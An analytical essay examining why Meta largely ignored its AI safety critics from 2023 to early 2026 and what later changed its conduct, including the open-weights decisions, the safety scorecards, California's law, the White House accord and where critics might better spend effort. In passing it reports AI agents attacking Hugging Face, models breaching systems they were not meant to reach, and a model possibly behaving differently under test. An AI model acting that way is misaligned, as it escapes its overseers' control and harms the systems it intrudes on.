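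Meta's largest gain came between December 2024 and July 2025, when its grade rose from an F to a D. In February 2025 it published its first safety framework, which gave the reviewers something to grade in an area where it had previously had almost nothing to show. But Meta had promised that document in May 2024, seven months before the institute published any grades, so the F can't have prompted the promise. The institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 between the two grades, so they aren't strictly comparable.

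The 2026 gain is also hard to attribute to the scorecard, because a company that expects a fine for lacking a framework will write one whether or not anyone grades it. Meta published its second framework in April, and the institute itself notes that five companies issued fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

Meta answered the institute's 2026 survey, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai. This is the only thing Meta did that it clearly would not have done without the index. Its answers may have given the public some new information, because the questions cover matters such as outside testing and internal use of models. Answering is also one of the 37 indicators, so Meta could improve its grade a little just by replying.

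The index's influence on Meta would be clearer if the company adopted a recommendation that only the index had made. In 2026 the institute asked Meta to set measurable thresholds for danger, have its framework audited and protect whistleblowers better. It said that Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a person to criticize a former employer. If Meta ended that practice, outsiders could see the change. Audits would be harder to credit to the institute, because the White House accord that Meta signed two months later also provides for external reviews.

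### Existential safety and the pledges to pause

Meta's grade for existential safety is still an F. For this grade, the reviewers assess whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, whether it monitors its own models for misbehaviour, and how much safety research it does or supports. They saw the loss-of-control rules in Meta's new framework and efforts by other companies as constructive, but judged them "entirely inadequate". Five other companies also got an F, while Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ and Google DeepMind a D.

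An F covers a wide range of scores, since xAI got one overall with a 0.65. Meta may therefore have improved somewhat in this area without reaching the next grade. Its F here is still well below its best result, a C- for safety frameworks. Meta has learned to write a risk policy that is acceptable by the industry's standards, but it hasn't persuaded the reviewers that it could control the superintelligent system it has declared it wants to build.

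The Future of Life Institute also found that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a dangerous level. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Meta's 2026 framework dropped the explicit promise to pause, but it also set a stricter condition for continuing work on a dangerous model.

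Anthropic also weakened its pledge, although it has had the highest grade in every edition of the index. If the prospect of a bad grade didn't stop the top-graded company from weakening its promise, it probably had little influence on Meta, which started with an F.

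## Explanations for Meta's weak response to its critics

Between 2023 and early 2025, Meta did almost nothing its critics asked for. It published Llama 2 six weeks after the senators wrote to Zuckerberg, and Llama 3 within seven months of the protest at its San Francisco office. It wrote a safety policy because it had promised governments one. Each common explanation for this implies how Meta would have behaved at other times, so readers can test it against the company's record.

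The evidence for these explanations varies a lot in quality. Meta's own filings show who controls the company and how it makes money. Most of what outsiders know about its turn away from open weights comes from journalists quoting unnamed employees. Claims about LeCun's influence, or the damage done by the critics' own mistakes, rest almost entirely on inference.

### Zuckerberg's votes

Zuckerberg controls 60.8 percent of the votes at Meta, according to the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026), so he can outvote all other shareholders combined. He holds only about 13.5 percent of the shares, but nearly all of his carry ten votes each, while the ones that ordinary investors buy carry one.

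His margin is larger in practice because many outside shareholders don't vote. He had about 66 percent of the votes present at the annual meeting in May, going by the attendance figures in Meta's filing (2026). Shareholders at that meeting rejected a slate of proposals from outside investors, Barchart (2026) reported. One proposal on the ballot would have given every share one vote. Its sponsor said that 88 percent of outside shareholders had backed the idea the year before.

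If Mark Zuckerberg's control explains Meta's response, critics would have little success working through investors or directors, and the company would change course quickly whenever he changed his mind. The record fits both predictions. The sponsor of the voting proposal also wrote that alarm over AI spending cut Meta's market value by $214 billion in October 2025, and Meta still planned to spend much more the next year. When executives discussed giving up open weights in 2025, they needed only Zuckerberg's approval.

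But Zuckerberg's voting control doesn't explain why he decided as he did, since he could also have used it to adopt every one of the critics' demands. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control most of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, yet the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a higher grade than Meta on existential safety. The filings show only that critics had to persuade Zuckerberg.

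### An advertising company that wants cheap models

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg openly gave business reasons for releasing Llama. He said Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for iPhones, and he didn't want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He also said Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server designs, because other companies adopted them and suppliers' prices fell. He argued, as Nolan reported, that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to their models.

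Suppose a very good model would earn Meta an extra $10 billion a year in advertising. If only one company sold such a model, it could charge Meta almost all of that. But if a free model would earn Meta $9 billion, nobody could charge it more than $1 billion for the better model. Meta therefore gains from free models even if it never sells one, and keeping the Llama weights private would have cost it some of that gain.

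If this explanation is right, Meta would publish weights while it had no AI product to sell and become more reluctant once it did. The evidence fits fairly well. Meta defended open weights when its revenue came from advertising, and reports in December 2025 described a model that Meta would charge for and might keep closed. However, executives had discussed a closed model as early as July, five months before the first reports of a plan to charge.

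The same facts could have made Meta more careful, though. The company had revenue of $201 billion and an operating profit of $83 billion in 2025, so it could easily have afforded to wait six months before each release. An AI company that depends on its next model to pay its bills is under much more pressure. So the advertising business helps explain why Meta liked open weights, but not why it tested Llama 3.1 so lightly.

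Meta also had less reason to do voluntarily what AI regulation would require if it expected to defeat that regulation. Platformer reported that the company had created four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. Platformer also noted that the policy proposals in Zuckerberg's August essay, including legal protection for distilling rivals' models, closely matched Meta's commercial interests.

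### LeCun's standing

LeCun may have made it easier for Meta to ignore its critics. He was a Turing Award winner on Meta's staff who called their fears baseless, so the company could treat the dispute as an ordinary scientific disagreement. He also attracted researchers who wanted to publish their work, which gave managers a reason to keep him happy. Both points are inferences from his position, and no published document shows that he changed a release decision.

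If Yann LeCun's influence was decisive, Meta should have moved towards its critics as he lost that influence, and some of the timing fits. Executives were discussing a closed model within weeks of Alexandr Wang joining Meta above LeCun in 2025. The framework that Meta published while LeCun was chief scientist dealt only with misuse and left out loss of control, the danger he dismissed most firmly. Meta added loss of control in April 2026, five months after LeCun announced his departure.

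However, while LeCun was still at Meta, the company conceded in the earlier framework that some models might be too dangerous to release. After he left, Zuckerberg published a long defence of open weights in August 2026 and released the weights of a far larger model in October. LeCun was probably a supporting influence. Critics spent years arguing with him, but he couldn't have given them what they wanted.

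### Allies and old scandals

Critics of open weights have had to oppose a large group of programmers, academics and start-ups who like getting the models for free. The programmer Willison thought it notable that Anthropic was absent from a July 2026 industry letter about open-weight models. Three days after the letter, Anthropic said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Legislators have little reason to propose a ban if even Anthropic won't ask for one.

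Meta also has an ally on its board. Marc Andreessen, a director since 2008, co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and campaigned against a California safety bill in 2024. Meta's proxy statement lists him as an independent director, but under stock exchange rules that mostly means independent of Meta's management and has no bearing on his views about AI safety.

But Meta's allies among developers seem to have helped it against regulators more than they influenced Meta itself. If they were the reason Meta kept publishing weights, it should have been afraid to disappoint them. In December 2025, eWeek's *From ‘Llama’ to ‘Avocado’* described developers as worried that Meta would stop giving its models away. Four months later, Meta launched Muse Spark without its weights.

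Years of scandals and hearings about privacy and children may also have made Meta less sensitive to criticism such as an F from a nonprofit. Its record European privacy fine, $1.3 billion, is less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue. California can fine a company at most $1 million for one violation of its AI safety law, and Meta took in that much in under three minutes, on average, in 2025.

Anthropic, by contrast, sells its models partly on a reputation for safety, so it could lose customers over a bad grade. People don't choose Instagram based on Meta's grade for existential safety. If this explanation is right, Meta should respond more to legal deadlines than to embarrassment, which is roughly what happened. The explanation also implies that embarrassment should work better from now on, because Meta has offered its models to outside developers since July 2026, and a business that builds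 its software on Muse Spark has reason to care whether the model behaves well.

### The critics' mistakes

The critics may be partly to blame. Elmore's announcement called models "fundamentally unsafe" when she actually objected to where the release policy would lead, and she also complained that Llama wasn't open enough. If mistakes like these were the main problem, clearer and more modest requests should have succeeded.

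A few critics may have influenced Meta's safety policy. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy asked Meta to test its open models without safeguards, and Meta's 2026 framework requires a very similar test. But OpenAI had already run such a test on gpt-oss in 2025, so Meta could have copied a competitor. The request was also easy to meet, unlike a demand to stop publishing weights altogether.

The senators' letter of June 2023 is a better test, because it was measured, specific and signed by people with subpoena power. Meta still published its next model. A better slogan that September would probably not have succeeded where the two senators had failed. The critics' errors somewhat damaged their credibility with people who knew the technology, but there is no evidence that the errors changed any decision at Meta.

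### How much has changed since

Meta barely responded to its critics until February 2025, but that description is much less accurate for 2026. By April 2026, Meta had written rules on loss of control, promised to retrain open models maliciously before releasing them, let Apollo Research test Muse Spark, and kept that model's weights private. These steps gave critics much of what they had asked for, at least on paper.

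Meta's critics had not gotten it to stop openly releasing powerful models, and it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in October. Meta had also dropped its explicit promise to pause, and its political committees were still fighting state laws.

From 2023 to 2026, Zuckerberg held a voting majority and Meta was an advertising company with a long record of fines. These facts help explain why Meta could ignore its critics, but because they stayed the same, they can't explain why its conduct changed. That explanation has to come from what was different by 2025, including the failure of Llama 4 and changes in Meta's executives, the laws and competition from China.

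### Why Muse Spark was closed

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, and they disappointed developers. It never released the largest, Behemoth. Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed the release because the model did poorly in internal tests, and testing reportedly stopped when the new superintelligence lab opened, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. Behemoth is the first large Llama that Meta is known to have held back, apparently because it was too weak, and nobody reported that it was too dangerous.

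That July, Wang and a few other senior members of the lab discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model, according to a New York Times report quoted by the technology writer Siegler. The report cited two people with knowledge of the matter. A spokesperson said at the time that Meta's position on open source was "unchanged", but added that the company had never released everything it developed. About two weeks later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

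In December, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Zuckerberg was turning the company towards a model that customers would pay to use. Meta called it Avocado internally, planned to launch it in the spring, and might keep it closed. Meta released Muse Spark the following April.

There are five plausible causes. Meta's decision to publish the weights of a newer Muse Spark helps test them, because a good explanation for closing the model should also fit with opening it six months later.

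| Possible cause | Present by July 2025? | Main evidence | Compatible with the October 2026 release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial return | Unclear; the first reports of a plan to sell are from December | Reporting | Yes, if customers will pay for the stronger Muse Wonder models |
| Chinese open models | Yes | Reporting and Zuckerberg's essay | Yes |
| New leadership | Yes | Reporting | Yes, but doesn't explain it |
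| Legal duties | Mostly not | Documents | Yes, but doesn't explain it |
| Safety criticism | Yes | A passage in Zuckerberg's letter, otherwise inference | Only if tests showed the model was safe without its safeguards |

The commercial explanation has the most direct support, though it still depends on people Bloomberg didn't name. It also fits how the rest of the industry behaves. A competitor can copy or build on a published model, so a company that wants to charge for its best model usually keeps the weights private. Meta knew this well because it was building on other companies' models itself. *Meta Said to Shift to Profit-Driven AI Model Development Using Alibaba's Qwen* (Sun, 2025) reports that Meta used Alibaba's open Qwen model, among others, to train Avocado.

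Muse Spark's release schedule fits less well with the idea that Meta was in a hurry to charge for its model. At its launch in April, the model mainly powered Meta's own AI app, and the July Meta report describes the later version as extending access to outside developers. Meta might have given them access sooner if it had been in a hurry, but it may have needed the time to build the service.

Competition from China could push a company to either close or open its models. It has been used to explain Meta doing both, so something else must have determined which one Meta chose. Benzinga's *Meta Resets AI, Hardware Plans* (2025) connected Meta's retreat from Llama to Llama 4's weak performance and the rise of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Once excellent free models were available from China, Meta no longer stood out by giving its own away, and anything it published could help those rivals.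 Yet *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported that when Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, Zuckerberg presented the move as a way of competing with China.

New leadership explains the timing well. Executives were discussing a closed model within weeks of Wang's arrival, and by the spring of 2026 he was driving AI decisions at Meta, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. But Zuckerberg brought in new leaders because he was unhappy with the old ones. LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 team had used different versions of the model on different benchmarks to get better scores, and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. Open source also lost support inside the company after Llama 4, according to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models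 for Avocado*. Llama 4's failure therefore both weakened the policy of releasing open models and brought in leaders with no attachment to it.

Legal duties are a poor explanation for closing the model. California's law, SB-53, applies to open and closed models alike, and the governor signed it in September 2025, two months after the discussions about Behemoth. European rules even exempt open models from some duties, unless the models are among the most powerful. Meta also showed little interest in anticipating regulators that summer, when it publicly refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers.

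California's SB-53 explains Meta's 2026 safety framework much better than pressure from critics does. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Meta's framework uses the same threshold. The law also counts a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks that companies must address, and Meta added loss of control to its framework three months after the law took effect. Meta may have had other reasons too, but it is hard to credit critics with these two changes when the law contains both.

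The remaining explanation is safety criticism, and the best evidence for it is Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter, in which he gave "novel safety concerns" as the reason for care about open releases. He had already allowed for such an exception in 2024, when he had no known plan to sell a model, so he didn't invent this reason for the occasion. However, a company about to charge for something it used to give away has a strong motive to cite safety rather than money.

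Meta rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons before adding safeguards, and those safeguards wouldn't have protected an open copy. Under its own rules, Meta had a safety reason to withhold the weights that April. But Bloomberg had reported that the model would likely be closed four months before Meta adopted those rules, and Meta published the weights of a more capable version in October. If danger had been the main reason for closing the model, Meta should have been able to cite tests showing that the newer version was safe after malicious retraining.

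The most likely explanation is that Llama 4 failed, Zuckerberg hired people who wanted a model good enough to sell, and they closed it for the usual business reasons. Safety concerns may have made the decision easier. The dates can rule out causes that came too late, such as the April framework, but they can't show which of the causes already present in July 2025 mattered. Internal revenue forecasts and risk assessments from that summer could help show this, as could testimony from people involved in the decision. Meta hasn't published the forecasts or assessments, though a lawsuit or congressional investigation might one day reveal them.

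### Wang, Hendrycks and the new safety staff

Meta once had far fewer ties to the safety community than its competitors did. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but none of Meta's leaders did. Critics had former colleagues they could call at the other companies, while their main contact at Meta was LeCun. If this lack of ties contributed to Meta's weak response, the company should have become more responsive after it began hiring people from the safety community in the summer of 2025.

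To some extent, Wang was one of them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety advised Wang's company, Scale AI, and worked closely with it to build tests. These included WMDP, which covers knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of extremely hard academic questions. In March 2025, three months before Meta hired him, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. They warned that a project to automate AI research could slip out of human control, and proposed that governments threaten sabotage to deter one another from attempting it.

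Wang had put his name to much the same fear twenty months before the November 2026 warning that Giella reported, and before he worked at Meta. Neither Meta's critics nor a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis can therefore have given him the idea. He was not a typical safety campaigner, though. In January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win the AI war. Zuckerberg wanted him to build superintelligence, and there is no report that his views on safety influenced the job offer.

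Some of Wang's colleagues came with him. Summer Yue, who ran safety research at Scale and worked on both of those tests, became Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, one of the two officers named in the 2026 framework. Nathaniel Li, WMDP's lead author, is the contact person on the Muse Spark 1.1 report. That report includes two scores for WMDP, on its biology and chemistry questions, and one for MASK, another test by researchers at Scale and the Center for AI Safety, which measures whether a model lies under pressure.

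Hiring is the clearest documented way the safety community's work entered Meta. People who had helped write the tests joined the company, which then published results on those tests. This does not prove that hiring caused the change. WMDP is popular, and Meta might have used it whoever ran the department. SB-53 would have required a framework in any case. The new staff probably influenced how well Meta did the work more than whether it did any.

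Any safety ideas that entered Meta with the people it hired came mainly from researchers who had been willing to work with AI companies all along. Hendrycks had praised the release of Llama 3.1, and neither he nor Wang had campaigned outside Meta's office. *Superintelligence Strategy* is about rivalry between states and contains little that Elmore would have welcomed.

### The employees who signed

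On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They didn't ask anybody to slow down yet. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison later reported 1,324.

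The GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the first day's list of signatories, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), includes 62 people from Meta, compared with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Meta is a much larger company than Anthropic, so a far smaller share of its employees signed. But most of Meta's staff work on things like advertising and headsets, and the seniority of some of the 62 is more striking than their number. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI lab, signed. So did Yue; the research vice president Dawn Song; and Ananya Kumar, a research lead in TBD Lab, the group that reportedly developed Avocado. At least eight of the Meta signatories gave job titles in safety, alignment, preparedness or frontier risk.

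Neither Zuckerberg nor Wang was among the named signatories that day, although Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was.

Several of the Meta signatories explained their positions. Zhao wrote that AI was advancing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". Michael Tontchev, who leads work on a platform for safety tests, expected superhuman AI in three to ten years and thought the means of controlling it were not on track to be ready. Song was more guarded, calling deliberate pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary and could do more harm than good if done badly. She wanted governments and companies to design it in advance because she thought nobody could do so safely during a crisis.

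Song also wrote that no single lab or country can set the pace of frontier AI while everyone else is racing. Seven weeks later, Zuckerberg wrote that each lab could set its own pace and that the industry needed no agreement. Meta had sympathetic people in senior jobs, but they didn't control its public position, and Wang sided with Zuckerberg that September. By November, Wang was saying that the whole industry would probably have to change direction, which is closer to what his chief scientist and risk director had signed in July. They may have influenced him, or he may have gone back to what he thought in 2025.

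The list shows where the signatories worked that day but not when they joined, so it can't show how many already had concerns when they arrived. Some certainly had jobs unconnected to AI safety. The Meta names include a network engineer, a content producer and Walker Smith, a data engineer who cited the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face as a clear warning. Such employees presumably formed their views as the rest of the public does, from the news and from researchers and campaigners.

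The effects of hiring and public pressure on Meta are hard to separate. The critics helped build the field that trained people like Yue and Li, and they helped get the danger covered in the newspapers that Meta's engineers read. The effect of any particular protest or letter on Meta still can't be detected, whereas the new staff are named on its reports. The two influences will be easier to separate if these staff leave. If Meta keeps running demanding tests under managers with no background in safety, the law or its customers must be requiring them. If the tests get weaker, the staff were probably the reason Meta ran demanding ones.

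## Whether the effort would have done more elsewhere

Nobody has shown that a protest, letter or scorecard changed what Meta released or how it tested its models. The effort may still have been worthwhile, because even a small chance of success can justify an attempt if success would prevent enough harm. Whether the critics chose badly depends on what else they could have done with the same time and money.

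### The break-even comparison

The value of criticizing an AI developer is the chance that the criticism changes its conduct, multiplied by the risk that the change would remove. Criticizing Meta is a better use of the same effort than criticizing another developer when this value is higher for Meta.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a $100,000 campaign against another developer has a 5 percent chance of working and, if it works, removes 2 units of risk, where a unit is a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe. On average, the campaign removes 0.1 units. Suppose also that Meta is one-fifth as likely to respond, so the same campaign there has a 1 percent chance of working. If a change at Meta also removed 2 units, the campaign would remove only 0.02 units on average. To match the other campaign, the change at Meta would have to remove 10 units, five times as much.

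Both quantities depend on what the critics ask for, since Meta can test a model without its safeguards much more easily than it can stop releasing open weights. A fair comparison has to use requests of similar difficulty.

We can't determine *p* from Meta's record. Suppose we count the senators' letter, the San Francisco protest and the AI Safety Index as three failures. Three failures would happen 97 percent of the time if each attempt had a 1 percent chance of working, and 73 percent of the time if each had a 10 percent chance. The record is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure. But at 10 percent, Meta would be the better target in the example even if a change there removed only 2 units.

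### Behind the frontier and at it

Forum writers in 2022 put Meta six months to two years behind the leading labs. The gap matters because withholding a model removes little risk if attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere. The table continues the invented example, in which a campaign against the other developer is worth 0.10.

| Meta's position | Risk removed by a change at Meta | Value of a campaign with a 1 percent chance |
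|---|---|---|
| Behind, with equally good open models available | 1 | 0.01 |
| Behind the best closed models, ahead of every open one | 10 | 0.10 |
| At the frontier, with its weights kept private | 2 | 0.02 |
| At the frontier, about to publish its weights | 30 | 0.30 |

Muse Glimmer belongs in the first row because Alibaba already offered an open model that was about as good. Meta belonged in the second row in July 2024, when Mowshowitz thought Llama 3.1 was the best open model. But Llama 3.1 itself was probably harmless, so most of those 10 units would have to come from later models that a change of policy would have kept private.

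Meta says it has since caught up. Zuckerberg told the Financial Times in October 2026 that the new Muse Wonder models had reached the frontier (Forlini, 2026, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*). Vals, an independent testing company, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks.

Meta keeps the Wonder weights private, which puts it in the third row. A change at Meta does about as much good as the same change at any other leading lab, so a critic might as well focus on the lab most likely to listen. The calculation would be very different if Meta were about to publish the Wonder weights, as it did with a version of Muse Spark six months after launching that model. The best time to criticize Meta is shortly before such a decision, but outsiders may not know when one is coming.

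### The Seoul pledge

Governments got Meta to write its first safety policy by asking many companies at once. METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published one that year. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish their own, and four more joined later. Meta published its framework in February 2025.

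The Seoul pledge probably did more to produce Meta's policy than any campaign against the company, which had published no such policy before it signed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in late 2023, so the pledge can't explain those. Signing didn't guarantee a policy, and by March 2025 METR could list only twelve companies that had one.

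METR compared the twelve policies on nine common elements. Meta's had eight, including conditions for halting development and release, and lacked only a timetable for testing. Five companies' policies had all nine. Six of the twelve treated automated AI research as a separate danger, but Meta's didn't. Each company chose its own dangers and thresholds, so the governments got Meta to write rules but let it decide how strict they were.

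The idea reached Meta without anyone having to convince Zuckerberg that his critics were right. A safety nonprofit proposed it, a sympathetic developer tried it, and governments then asked other developers to adopt it.

### The White House accord

The September 2026 accord began with Zuckerberg. He had been talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, had broken the story the day before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. Leaders of six companies signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not.

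Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

- Internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team that checks those controls.
- An external auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

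Critics had wanted some of the accord's controls, though none of the four layers requires anyone to slow down. In July, for example, the Future of Life Institute had asked Meta to have its framework audited. But Zuckerberg had already promised in August that independent directors would review releases, and he had endorsed outside evaluators two weeks before the signing. He was proposing controls he had largely accepted, so the accord may have added more to other companies' commitments than to Meta's.

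Recent accidents are a more likely cause of the accord than the criticism of Meta. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models got into systems they weren't supposed to reach, and the accord addresses exactly that problem.

The accord had no penalties or timetable when the companies signed it, but on 3 December they agreed on some dates with the administration. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies say only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January.

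Even with dates, the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But another law firm, Arnold & Porter, explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company. If Meta skipped the audit and one of its models then caused harm, the victims' lawyers could cite the promise in court.

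### Laws, lawsuits and elections

Meta has been less willing to accept rules that others wrote. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, and the next year it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice. The contrast with the White House accord suggests that Meta doesn't mind making safety promises as long as it has a say in the wording.

A company has little reason to fight a rule it already follows, so Meta's opposition is some evidence that these rules would have changed its conduct. But Meta might instead have objected to the paperwork or feared that stricter rules would come next.

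SB-53, the later California law that probably shaped Meta's 2026 framework, caps fines at $1 million per violation. By contrast, Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 states in 2026 over social media's harm to underage users, and had to make substantive changes to its platform, according to the Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*. The settlement came after the harm and had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but it shows that enough legal pressure can make Meta change a product.

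Meta also tries to influence who writes the laws. It put $65 million into its four political committees, though it later took some of that back. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that one committee refunded $22 million in July and August and another refunded $3 million. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" without explaining them. Meta had still spent or committed about $40 million.

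People worried about AI safety spent more than that. Public First, a group funded partly by Anthropic and Amodei, put over $63 million into the 2026 midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won, including Scott Wiener, the architect of California's AI law. The group spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, but he lost his primary. Leading the Future, a rival network backed by the Meta director Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Its higher success rate means little because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

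*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the elections gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump has resisted new AI safety rules, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds they would need to override a veto on their own. But congressional committees can investigate without his signature, and incoming chairs, who have promised to examine AI companies, could demand Meta's unpublished risk assessments.

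A law has a clear advantage in *r* over criticism of Meta alone, because it can cover every developer in its territory, but its *p* is hard to estimate. Not all of the critics could have switched to lobbying, since someone who is good at finding flaws in a safety framework may be a poor lobbyist.

### Evaluators and employees

People who work with Meta can probably make small improvements more easily than people who attack it. Apollo Research's finding about Muse Spark led Meta to investigate whether the model behaved differently in tests, but Meta still launched it. Meta staff who came from safety research probably improved the tests too.

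Suppose a researcher who joins Meta has a 30 percent chance of improving a test in a way that removes half a unit of risk. On the invented scale used earlier, the expected reduction is 0.15 units, more than from the campaign against the other developer. But if Meta would otherwise have hired someone with a 20 percent chance of making the same improvement, the researcher raises the chance by only 10 percentage points, which reduces expected risk by 0.05 units. If the job also involves making Meta's models more capable, the benefit could disappear.

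Outside evaluators need Meta's permission, and one that embarrasses the company may not be invited back. The accord doesn't obviously solve this, since the companies hire their own auditors. Elmore and others who want development to stop would also have trouble doing this work without giving up their position.

### More responsive developers

Other companies seem more receptive. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for tighter rules on 30 November 2026, citing their own decisions to pause the testing and release of some models. But critics may not deserve credit for those decisions. OpenAI had good reason to be careful after its agents attacked Hugging Face, whether or not anybody was protesting.

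Protests at such companies haven't clearly been more effective. In March 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race rallied outside Anthropic's office with between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The protest isn't known to have changed what Anthropic did. So Meta might be less than five times harder to influence than its competitors.

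But a change at another company can spread to Meta. Anthropic had a safety policy more than a year before Meta did, and OpenAI had trained copies of an open model for malicious tasks before Meta promised to do the same. Suppose Meta copies one in ten of the changes that critics win elsewhere. In the earlier example, a change at the other developer then removes 2 units of risk there plus, on average, a tenth of what the same change would remove at Meta. The break-even point for criticizing Meta directly rises from 10 units to 20, because at 20, a campaign aimed at either company removes 0.2 units on average.

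This works for tests and written policies, which are easy to copy, but not for a slowdown. If OpenAI stopped training new models for two months, Meta could overtake it.

### One company that refuses

Forlini made the strongest argument for concentrating on Meta, which was that a joint slowdown depends on every company taking part. If every company except Meta agreed to slow down, the others would have to speed up again or let Meta pass them. Zuckerberg had just repeated that he rejected the idea of a joint slowdown.

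Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Five developers must all agree. Four of them each have a 90 percent chance of agreeing and Meta has a 10 percent chance, so the chance that all five agree is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 6.6 percent. Raising Meta's chance by one percentage point adds about 0.66 points to the overall chance, nine times as much as the 0.07 points from raising another company's chance by the same amount. Meta would then be the better target even if the same effort raised its chance by only one-fifth as much.

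A related argument doesn't require any agreement. If Meta released something dangerous, its competitors could point to it when defending their own releases. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". Persuading Meta to be careful would also help keep the others careful.

However, the weakest-link argument assumes that Meta is the only likely holdout. Forlini noted that some people think a slowdown would also need Chinese companies to agree. If we add one Chinese developer with a 10 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that every company agrees falls to about 0.66 percent. Even if Meta were certain to agree, it would rise only to 6.6 percent.

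A slowdown without Meta would also have some value, particularly if Meta were behind. With a one-year lead, the other companies could stop for most of a year before Meta caught up. A lead that long may have been realistic in 2022, but it is much less so if Meta has reached the frontier.

Critics may also have no way of getting Meta's agreement, valuable as it would be. Zuckerberg can't be outvoted, and he has already heard the case for slowing down from the heads of rival labs. If there is no chance of persuading him, the ninefold advantage doesn't matter. Governments can make a company comply without persuading it, so the possibility that one company will hold out is a better reason to work on laws and treaties than to hold another protest at Meta.

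### Other people who hear the criticism

Critics of Meta are also talking to people who might have power over it. Transformer argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large corporations. Investors have much less at Meta because of Zuckerberg's voting shares, but customers, workers and voters could still influence the company.

In a November 2026 exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But that concern had grown during a backlash against data centres and a series of AI-enabled hacks, and presumably few voters had read a critique of Meta's threat scenarios. In a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI. A campaign about children or data centres would probably draw more people, although some safety advocates fear it would end up dropping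 the catastrophic risks.

Legislators can make better use of detailed criticism. A committee preparing to question Meta could ask whether the company tested Muse Spark 1.2 with the safeguards removed, because critics have already explained why that matters. This is a good reason to have written the analysis, but legislators need only one careful version of it.

Meta's staff also hear the criticism, but the 62 of them who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development could have reached the same view by reading about OpenAI.

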